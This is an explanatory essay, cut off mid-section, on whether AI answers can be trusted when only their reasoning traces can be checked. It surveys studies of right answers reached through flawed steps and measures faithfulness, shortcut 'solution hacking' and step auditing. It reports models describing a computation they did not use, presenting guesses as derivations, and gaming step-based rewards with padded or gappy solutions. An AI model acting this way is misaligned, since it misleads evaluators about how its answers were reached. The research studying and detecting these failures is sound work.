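# Whether to Trust an AI Model's Answer When Only Its Reasoning Can Be Checked

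## What a right answer shows about the reasoning behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict text one piece at a time. Many now write out some working before answering a hard question, and this text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. People ask these models for things like a diagnosis, a forecast or a derivation nobody has done before, where there is no ground truth, meaning no established right answer to score the model's against. The evaluator, the person deciding whether to rely on the answer, can read the trace but cannot look the answer up.

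Bad arithmetic can give a right answer. Striking out both 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which this works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are so few because of how the digits must be related. If the numerator is 10a + b and the denominator is 10b + c, where b is the digit struck out, the trick works only when (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c. This rearranges to b = 9ac/(10a − c), which must equal a single whole digit, as it does when a = 1 and c = 4 give 36/6 = 6. The trick fails on 356 of the 360 proper fractions of this form that contain no zeros, but a pupil who used it would get full marks on homework containing only 16/64 and 19/95.

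### Right and wrong answers, sound and faulty reasoning

Reasoning is sound, and so supports the answer, when its premises are true and its steps follow. The reasoning can be sound or unsound and the answer right or wrong, which gives four possible cases. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted how often each case occurred in model output. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the 237 solutions, and two AI models looked for it in all of them by debating each other. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed what.

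| | No false step | A false step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 130 | 24 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 83 |

The zero holds almost by definition, because true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion. This is strictly true only of deduction, since a careful forecast from true evidence can still turn out wrong. A reader who finds an apparently sound derivation of a wrong answer should suspect a missed error or a faulty answer key. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

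Like the cancelled sixes, the 24 solutions in the top right of the table contain a false step but reach the right answer, so a right answer does not prove that the reasoning was clean. It is still good evidence, because 84% of solutions with right answers contained no false step, compared with 55% of all solutions. Of the solutions with a false step, 22% still ended in the right answer, so finding a mistake is strong evidence against an answer but does not refute it. These percentages come from one set of questions and three models.

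An evaluator without ground truth isn't told whether a solution's answer is correct, and has to read the reasoning to judge whether it contains an error. This is hard even for experts. The physicists and the AI debate agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79.3% of the cases both had covered. People learn whether the answer was correct only later, when the experiment is over or the biopsy comes back. Instead of waiting, the evaluator can use a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, to measure how well a check works before relying on it where the answers are unknown.

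### This answer and the next question

An evaluator may want to know how likely this answer is to be right, or whether the same method would also get the next question right. Philosophers have long distinguished these questions. In Plato's *Meno*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* recounts, Socrates points out that a traveller with a merely true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the road. Linda Zagzebski, a contemporary philosopher, similarly argues that a good cup of coffee from an unreliable machine is worth no less than an equally good cup from a reliable one. But the machine's record matters to someone deciding whether to use it again.

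But the coffee argument assumes that somebody has tasted the coffee. Without ground truth, nobody can check the answer that way, and the record of the method becomes much of the evidence about whether it is right. Someone who knew only that a pupil reduces fractions like 16/64 by crossing out the shared digit should put the chance that any one result is right at about 1 in 90.

In *Not What You Meant* (2026), some language models answered a question correctly using reasoning that fails on a closely related question. The task was to work out what follows from a set of logical rules. A conclusion follows "skeptically" if it holds in every stable model of the rules (roughly, every self-supporting set of conclusions that the rules allow) and "credulously" if it holds in at least one. Some sets of rules have no stable model, so everything follows skeptically, because there is no counterexample,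 and nothing follows credulously. A language model that overlooks this and applies the rules forward still gets the skeptical answer right. *Not What You Meant* therefore counts an answer as earned only if the reasoning trace states the decisive fact, that the rules have no stable model. Nearly all the answers from frontier models were earned, but only one of a Qwen model's 23 correct skeptical answers was, and none of Llama 3's 25. These two models gave far fewer correct answers on the credulous version, where applying the rules forward leads to the wrong answer.

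### Sound, faithful and load-bearing

Soundness is a property of the written argument, while a trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not that computation was any good. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the written steps make a difference to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that they not leave out a critical cause. The paper lists soundness as a fourth requirement but grants that a faithful trace may lack it, since a model can reason badly. It is simpler to treat soundness and faithfulness separately.

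A model's stated reasoning can be sound but unfaithful to how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found features that behaved like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") working alongside others that did the addition. When they asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives 95, but the model's description left out the lookup table.

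Reasoning can be faithful but unsound. For example, the pupil who strikes out the sixes in the fraction and writes "I cancelled the sixes" has accurately recorded a bad method.

Epistemologists draw a similar line between having good reasons and using them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but she ignores it and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Her evidence is still good, and anyone else could rely on it. Likewise, if an evaluator can check every step of the argument in a trace and it is sound, the conclusion holds however the model reached it. Faithfulness starts to matter when the evaluator has to accept some steps without checking them, or wants to predict how the model will do next time. Barez and colleagues discuss a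 model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it may also hide a systematic fault in the copying and make the model seem more trustworthy than it is.

A trace can also look worse than the computation behind it. In one pattern that Barez and colleagues describe, a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13", the correct figure, without noting the change. The written steps would not have led to the answer if followed literally.

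Errors also differ in how much hangs on them. A step is load-bearing if the written argument needs it, so that the argument no longer supports the answer once the step fails. In one of the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down", correctly, and gave as its reason that the amplitude decreases. But the question was about the frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. Take that step away and nothing supports the answer. Only two of the 24 flawed-but-correct solutions failed in this way. The other errors sat in side remarks, in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, or in calculations whose exact result did not affect the conclusion. (Barez and colleagues also use "load-bearing" for text that the model's computation needs, which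 is a question about faithfulness.)

### How models learn to write reasoning

According to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, written reasoning began in 2022 as a prompting trick, when users found that language models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if shown worked examples or told to think step by step. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out such reasoning without being asked and use it as input as they continue writing. Developers typically train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Mathematics and code suit this well because a program can check the result. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound derivation and a lucky one receive the same reward. Developers can also grade individual steps, but they then need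 a way to judge each step. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write reasoning that accurately reflects how they reach their answers.

### Older versions of the worry

Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Russell wrote in 1948 that the man gains a true belief about the time but "cannot be said to have knowledge" (quoted in OpenStax's *Knowledge*). Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gives cases in which the believer also has good reasons. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it.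 His inference is valid and his conclusion is true, but he relied on the false premise that Jones would get the job. In the example of the cancelled sixes, the error is instead an invalid step from a true premise.

One proposed repair was to require that a belief not rest on any falsehood. An evaluator applies roughly the same test when searching a trace for false steps. This requirement does not rule out every kind of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of James, who sees a lifelike robot dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. The field does contain a real dog, but it is hidden from his view. James is right by accident, even though he has arguably inferred nothing from a falsehood.

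Machine learning researchers found the problem in programs that wrote no reasoning. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program can get this right by noticing that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but that rule gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the standard training data, 2,158 examples fitted the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. The researchers tested four systems that scored well on the ordinary test, including BERT, then the state of the art. On new examples where this rule or two narrower versions of it gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding examples of this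 kind to the training data reduced the problem.

Researchers came to call this shortcut learning. The shortcut was exposed by a new set of questions with known answers, chosen so that the shortcut and real inference would give different answers. An evaluator can run this kind of test on a calibration set, but not on the question whose answer is missing.

### The dispute in 2026

The researchers who spoke to Quanta disagreed about how much a model's reasons matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it "more interesting and more productive" to talk about which problems the models can solve than to explain the successes away. His strong example is the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart, which an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026. Bubeck said that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone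 can look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces, so an outside evaluator may be reading an edited version of a text whose faithfulness was already in doubt.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that writing out reasoning makes models more accurate, but says the text doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer and that much of it can be removed without harm. She wants "the right answer for the right reason" because that would let people trust the systems, including in fields where nobody can verify the answer.

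Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University denies that traces describe a model's reasoning. His working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, the trace helps the way mumbling to oneself can jog the memory, and its literal meaning may not matter. His laboratory reported in 2025 that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Bubeck dismisses that year's critical papers and blames one set of results, from Apple, on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Everyone Quanta interviewed agreed that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest ones. Kambhampati's hypothesis is therefore least tested on the models people most want to rely on.

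Kambhampati's claim, even if right, is about faithfulness, meaning whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model retrieves a proof by association, the proof is still valid as long as its steps hold. But a convincing trace doesn't safely show that the model has a method that will work on the next question.

Bubeck's position is strongest where someone can verify the result. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line or use a proof checker such as Lean, and a programmer can run the code. Mitchell herself offers AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a tool that seems to work even though nobody understands its inner workings. Bubeck's position weakens as checking gets harder. Kambhampati's account also gives reason to expect models to do best in mathematics and coding, because checkable results make training there so effective.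 Success in those fields is therefore a poor guide to how often a model is right about a legal judgement or a long-range forecast.

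## How right answers come from faulty reasoning, and how often

In the physics study described above, 24 of the 154 right answers had a false step in the reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how such solutions arise in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it only for right final answers, and had it attempt each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks four times. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training read the solutions and sorted those with right answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

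| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The model performs an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | The model tests a few cases and asserts the rule for all of them | 21 |
| Miracle step | The reasoning breaks down, then the right result appears with no derivation | 21 |
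| Unverified assumption | The model assumes something unproved that happens to hold | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | A mistake does not affect what the question asks for | 15 |

The most common type of error is often the easiest to fix. If a solution divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and x is in fact 2, one extra line fixes it. An unverified assumption can be more serious. A model looking for the largest triangle that meets some condition may assume that the triangle is equilateral. If that is true, the model gets the right area but skips the hard part of the problem.

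In one of the coincidences, the question gave a point's position after six rounds of a three-move process (reflect in the x-axis, shift up by 2, reflect in the y-axis) and asked where the point had started. The model undid the moves in the right order but counted each move as a round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Every two rounds return a point to where it began, so undoing two gave the same correct answer as undoing six, (−7, −1). If the question had said four rounds, the same method would have given the wrong answer, (−7, 3).

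Errors can also cancel. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that finds a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way. Other errors are irrelevant to the question. A model that finds x = −5 instead of 5 still gets the right answer if the question asks for the absolute value of x.

Larger models also extend patterns from a few cases. One problem asked for the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row of a triangular array. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet worked through the early rows, found that a key quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that its values repeat.

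*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of recalled and guessed answers from physics and chemistry. In one, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length. It got stuck on the tension analysis, wrote "I've seen this" and correctly answered that the rope forms a parabola. In another, it had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It thought of thallium sulphate first, checked that it fits, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

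### Whether miracle steps come from memory

In a miracle step, the model gives the right answer even though its reasoning doesn't lead there. For example, it writes a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the right answer, x = 73. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized the answer. To test this, they had it answer each problem without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other types of flaw. Across the four full benchmarks, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%.

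Mang and colleagues considered other explanations. The problems were not easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt even with reasoning. Blind guessing is also not enough to explain the results. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model did comparably well on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions. They concluded that memorised answers from the training data probably contributed, though they call the link correlational.

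The evidence that models recall these answers from memory is suggestive but limited. The annotators found only 21 miracle steps, so the 83% is probably based on few problems. A model can also do some calculation without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when adding 36 and 59. For a question whose answer was 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which suggests approximate calculation at least as much as memory.

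Questions newer than a model's training data give a cleaner test, because the model cannot have memorised the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the 2025 AIME, which came out after the training cutoff of their base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per question. With enough attempts, the base model found right answers to about as many questions as a version with further training in reasoning, but it was much less likely to produce an attempt that also had sound reasoning. Luck is a better explanation than memorisation for these right answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

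Stronger models make these mistakes too, but less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which their small model had reached every right answer through flawed reasoning, then checked four leading models' solutions to them by hand in 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen because they invite flawed solutions, so the rates should be lower on ordinary questions. The annotators noted that o4-mini wrote very terse solutions, which may have left out steps it had taken.

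### Solution hacking

Ren and colleagues asked whether a model had used the kind of reasoning that a question was meant to test. They call a solution hacked if its final answer is right but the model replaces that reasoning with a shortcut at an essential step and so gives no valid derivation. The shortcut might be a numerical search, a guess or a formula recalled from memory. The same technique can be legitimate in another solution. For example, testing candidate compounds is fine if the model first derives the conditions the compound must satisfy and then rules out the other candidates.

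The definition covers two faults that matter differently to an evaluator: bypassing the knowledge a question tests and failing to prove the answer. In the main mathematical example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried runs of primes nearby until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the question was testing. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The search gives little evidence of the model's grasp of number theory, but it proves the answer. The thallium solution is worse for the evaluator because its check does not rule out the alternatives.

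Ren and colleagues sampled 300 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One expert with a PhD in the subject labelled each solution as hacked or clean, without knowing the result of an earlier AI check. The experts labelled 35.2% of the solutions as hacked (45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry). These percentages don't estimate how often the models hack in general, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that the AI check had flagged.

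They then built a detector in which the same three models vote without seeing the reference answer. If one of the models wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the solution is flagged only if the other two both vote to flag it. The detector caught 61% of the solutions that experts called hacked (its sensitivity) and passed 83% of those they called clean (its specificity). Sensitivity was 76% in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where catching a hack often means redoing the chemistry. Some hacks also look like careful work. One solution included a supposedly exhaustive check that a number was prime, and an early version of the detector accepted it. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is not prime, since it equals 23² × 1,867.

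The detector flagged 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, including solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers to the competition and exam questions, it flagged 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest share, and 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the highest, an older model included as a weak reference. It flagged 11.0% for Kimi K3 and between 18% and 29% for each of the other eight models. Newer versions mostly hacked less than older ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 hacked more than Opus 4.7.

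Ren and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds because the detector's misses outnumber its false alarms, but that is true only when hacks are common. If the detector catches 61% of hacks and wrongly flags 17% of clean solutions, it undercounts hacks only when they make up more than about 30% of all solutions. The error rates also vary with the material. The detector flagged only 2.2% of textbook solutions, so it can't have wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. The lower-bound claim is more plausible for the hardest questions. When Ren and colleagues used the expert labels to correct their earlier, single-model check, their estimates for the three models rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

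### Forbidding shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also told the same three models not to take shortcuts. They wrote four versions of the instruction, each letting the model decline if it could not find a rigorous solution. They collected 1,008 solutions to hard problems with each version. "Derived" answers in the table are right answers that the detector did not flag.

| Instruction | Right | Right and derived | Declined |
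|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only possible one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Derive the answer, but search exhaustively if that is the intended method | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

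Under the strictest instruction, in the last row, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from answers reached by shortcuts and 3.4 from derived answers. The other three instructions barely reduced the number of derived answers. Ren and colleagues infer that much of the lost score had never reflected an ability to solve the problems. On competition mathematics, however, derived accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the instruction required proof that the answer was the only possible one. The models could apparently derive some of these answers but did not do so without that instruction.

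An evaluator without ground truth can see when a model declines to answer, but an instruction that lets the model decline is a weak filter for wrong answers. With the ordinary request, 41.5% of answers were right. With the strictest instruction, the models answered 77.5% of the time and were right in 43% of those cases; the best of the four instructions reached 46%. The models withheld many right answers along with the wrong ones. A model may also respond by presenting a guess as a derivation, and the detector, which uses only the text, tends to miss recalled answers when the check that follows reads like analysis.

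### Why the counts differ

Other researchers have counted right answers reached through faulty reasoning while studying how to train models. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of right answers from three open models, using another model, Qwen3-32B, as judge. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) found flaws in 26% of right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Claude as judge. In one of their examples, the problem is to work out how many weighings it takes to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model starts by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest, which reveals almost nothing, since 3 grams should be lighter than 8 anyway. It still gives the right answer, two.

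Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, got much lower figures because they asked a narrower question. They took multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages, cut the final answer from each reasoning trace, and asked a judge model which option the remaining text supported. Depending on the model and language, the text failed to support the model's own answer in 0.9% to 13.3% of all cases. For right answers alone, the range is about 0.6% to 9%, calculated from their separate figures for wrong answers. A trace can pass this test even if it relies on a false fact, as long as it clearly supports the chosen option. The judge was also weak, matching the human consensus on only 62.5% of 24 test cases.

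| Study | What counts as a flaw | Judge | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | An error or logical gap | People | 38% |
| Ding and colleagues | An invalid step | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| Ye and colleagues | Any flaw in the reasoning | Claude | 26% |
| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut in place of the expected derivation | Vote of three models | 8–44% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Reasoning that does not support the model's own answer | Llama 4 Scout | 0.6–9% |

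A false step, an unsupported step and a bypassed method are different faults, and counting each gives a different result. The coin solution contains a false step. The thallium solution contains none, since the sulphate is 81% thallium, but its conclusion lacks support. The search for the six primes has neither fault but bypasses the intended method. Ren and colleagues measured how much such counts differ by running a conventional step checker on right answers they had already sorted into hacked and clean. It found no error in 14.7% of the hacked solutions and at least one in 53.0% of the clean ones.

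*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports a figure that sounds higher, 38%, but fits none of these categories. It covers 480 attempts at ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. A judge model read each reasoning trace and scored whether it showed an understanding of the concept. In 38% of attempts, the score didn't match whether the answer was correct. That includes wrong answers from sound understanding, so at most 38% of attempts reached a correct answer from flawed understanding.

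The choice of questions matters as much as the definition. Ding and colleagues had people check 20 right answers on each of three tests from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B after answer-only training. The solutions were flawed for 4 of the 20 on the 2024 AIME, 1 on the 2025 AIME, and 10 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Guessing could account for much of the difference. The model scored 51% on GPQA-Diamond, the same score expected from a model that knew the answer to 35% of four-option questions and guessed the rest. About a third of that model's right answers would be guesses. Being usually right is therefore less reassuring when a model chooses between a few options than when it has to give a formula.

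### Does training on final answers reinforce faulty reasoning?

Wen and colleagues argue that answer-only training makes bad reasoning less likely on average, even though it rewards lucky and sound solutions alike. They analyse GRPO, a common method in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same question and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

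Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward, the average advantage of sound attempts in a large group is (α − μ)/σ, which equals (1 − p)(α − β)/σ. For flawed attempts it is −p(α − β)/σ. So if sound attempts are right more often than flawed ones (α > β), their advantage is positive on average and that of flawed attempts is negative.

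Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts, 40 with sound reasoning and 60 with flawed reasoning, and that 90% of the sound attempts and 20% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. The average reward is 0.48. The average advantage is about +0.84 for the sound attempts and −0.56 for the flawed ones. But each of the 12 flawed attempts that reached the right answer has an advantage of +1.04, the same as a sound attempt with a right answer. The average for flawed attempts is negative only because the other 48 reached wrong answers.

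The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any particular shortcut. By the same arithmetic, training strengthens a shortcut whenever its success rate is above the group's average. If the average is 48% and the model habitually jumps to a remembered answer that is right 80% of the time, training will strengthen that habit. Ye and colleagues make the related point that training can raise the average reward either by making sound reasoning more common or by making unsound reasoning reach the right answer more often.

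Wen and colleagues concede that α > β may fail when biases from earlier training lead to right answers by accident. Figures from Ren and colleagues suggest that this could happen with strong models. Claude Opus 4.7's solutions that were flagged for shortcuts had right answers about 43% of the time, and its unflagged ones about 42%. This is not a direct comparison of flawed with sound reasoning, because the unflagged group includes honest attempts with mistakes in them.

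The pressure towards sound reasoning also disappears once a model gets every attempt at a question right, because all the attempts then earn the same reward and training favours none of them over the others. This fits what Wen and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen2.5-32B. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising. But after 180 steps, the model was getting most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge soundness, though they ran it several times per solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

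Two other teams trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on final answers and got different results. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of right answers stayed at around 30%. Ye and colleagues found flaws in 26% of right answers before training and 8% afterwards. The teams used different training problems and different judges. Ye and colleagues also do not show that they used the same questions before and after training, and easier questions alone would lower the share. On this evidence, answer-only training sometimes reduces the flawed share and sometimes leaves it unchanged. None of these experiments shows the share rising, but if accuracy rises while the share stays at 30%, the model produces more right answers with flawed reasoning than before.

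Penalising flawed solutions can improve on answer-only training. Ding and colleagues' method, FAPO, gives a sound right answer 1, a flawed right answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the average reward is the share of sound right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, the average is below 0, so flawed right answers score above it and are reinforced. Once sound right answers outnumber wrong ones, flawed right answers score below the average and are discouraged. For the 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38.9% to 42.4% and cut the flawed share of right answers from 15.5% to 7.1%, according to the judge model. On GPQA-Diamond, the flawed share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%.

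Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses a model that scores individual steps to decide which solutions to train on. Discarding the lower-scoring half of right answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. After training with PROF, 6% of right answers had flawed reasoning instead of 8%. When Ye and colleagues added the step scores directly to the reward, the model wrote long, repetitive solutions that earned more reward, and accuracy fell below that of answer-only training. Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, and their model wrote down only the steps it was confident of and skipped the rest. An evaluator reading traces from such a model would find fewer errors and more gaps.

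Mang and colleagues trained their model against a marking scheme written for each problem, and report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. That count leaves out flawed solutions that got full marks under the marking scheme, which this kind of training cannot correct. Their human annotators found a smaller change overall. They judged the reasoning flawed in 152 of 403 right answers (38%) after answer-only training, and in 153 of 457 (33%) after training with the marking schemes. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304.

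## Auditing the steps of the reasoning

The auditor is the person or model that reads a reasoning trace for errors. The audit is answer-blind if the auditor has no reference answer. The number of solutions found to be flawed depends heavily on what counts as an error, so the auditor should define that before starting to read.

### The procedure on a short derivation

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, had a model write false opening steps for competition problems. In one problem, a square and a regular heptagon lie in the same plane and share the side AD. The question asks for the angle BAC, between the next side of the heptagon and the next side of the square. The planted error is a wrong formula for the interior angle of a regular polygon. A solution that carries on from it might run like this:

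1. Perhaps the angle is 360/7 degrees. No, that is the angle at the heptagon's centre. Start again.
2. Each interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides measures 180n/(n − 2) degrees.
3. The heptagon has n = 7, so its angle at A is 1260/5 = 252 degrees.
4. The square's angle at A is 90 degrees.
5. The square lies outside the heptagon, so these two angles and BAC make a full turn of 360 degrees.
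6. BAC is therefore 360 − 252 − 90 = 18 degrees.

The auditor first splits the trace into steps that each make one claim, roughly as the numbering does here. Software often splits at line breaks instead, which is quick but can put several claims into one step.

Then the auditor needs a rule for what counts as an error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) told annotators to mark a step wrong if it miscalculates, does not follow, applies a theorem whose conditions do not hold, omits a case or builds on an earlier wrong step. By that rule, steps 3 and 6 are wrong because they build on step 2, even though their own arithmetic is correct. It helps to record that they only inherit an error, because correcting step 2 may correct them too. Omitted cases need a separate check, since the trace may contain no line to mark as wrong.

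Step 1 explores an approach that the model then abandons. The guess in that step does not count against the argument, but the auditor should check that no later step uses a result from step 1.

Step 2 is the first false step. Trying a general formula on a familiar case is a quick way to test it. For a square, n = 4, and the formula gives 360 degrees instead of 90. The correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n. The auditor looks for the first false step because later steps may start from false premises, which makes them harder to judge fairly.

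To find out whether the conclusion depends on the error, the auditor can correct it and rework the later steps. The heptagon's angle becomes 900/7 degrees and BAC becomes 990/7, or about 141 degrees, so the conclusion does depend on step 2. It would not if step 3 had taken the correct angle from a table instead of using the formula. A model can also recover from an early error. Amjith and colleagues had Qwen3-4B continue from openings that contained an error like this one. After ordinary training on final answers, it still got 19 of 100 problems right, compared with 41 of 100 without a planted error.

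Step 5 is unsupported because only the accompanying drawing, not the wording of the problem, shows that the square is outside the heptagon. If the square were inside, the correct angle would be 270/7, or about 39 degrees, so the answer depends on this step. An auditor without the drawing should record the step as unsupported and look for evidence, rather than call it false or accept it because it sounds reasonable.

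### Models that check steps

Careful human audits are slow. Pandit and colleagues' annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade one olympiad solution and 63 minutes to review someone else's grading, even though they had the official solutions and most had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. So developers have trained models to do the auditing.

A process reward model reads a problem and the solution so far and scores each new step. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using primary-school problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less labelling, but getting sound steps required feedback on the steps or a reward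 model that imitated it. The researchers cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. Their process reward model estimated the chance that each step was correct, and they multiplied these chances to score the solution. When the model chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

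Because human labels are expensive, later developers often labelled steps automatically, by having a model continue from each step many times and counting how often it reached the known right answer. As Pandit and colleagues point out, this score measures whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. A lucky shortcut can therefore score well. Ye and colleagues add that process reward models often misjudge unusual responses to difficult problems, and those are the ones an evaluator without ground truth most needs to check.

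A generative verifier is a language model that writes a critique of the solution before giving its verdict. Developers can state the rules for errors in the prompt and let the model reason longer about hard cases. *Hard2Verify* tested both kinds of checker, and most of the generative verifiers did better.

### How often auditors pass flawed solutions

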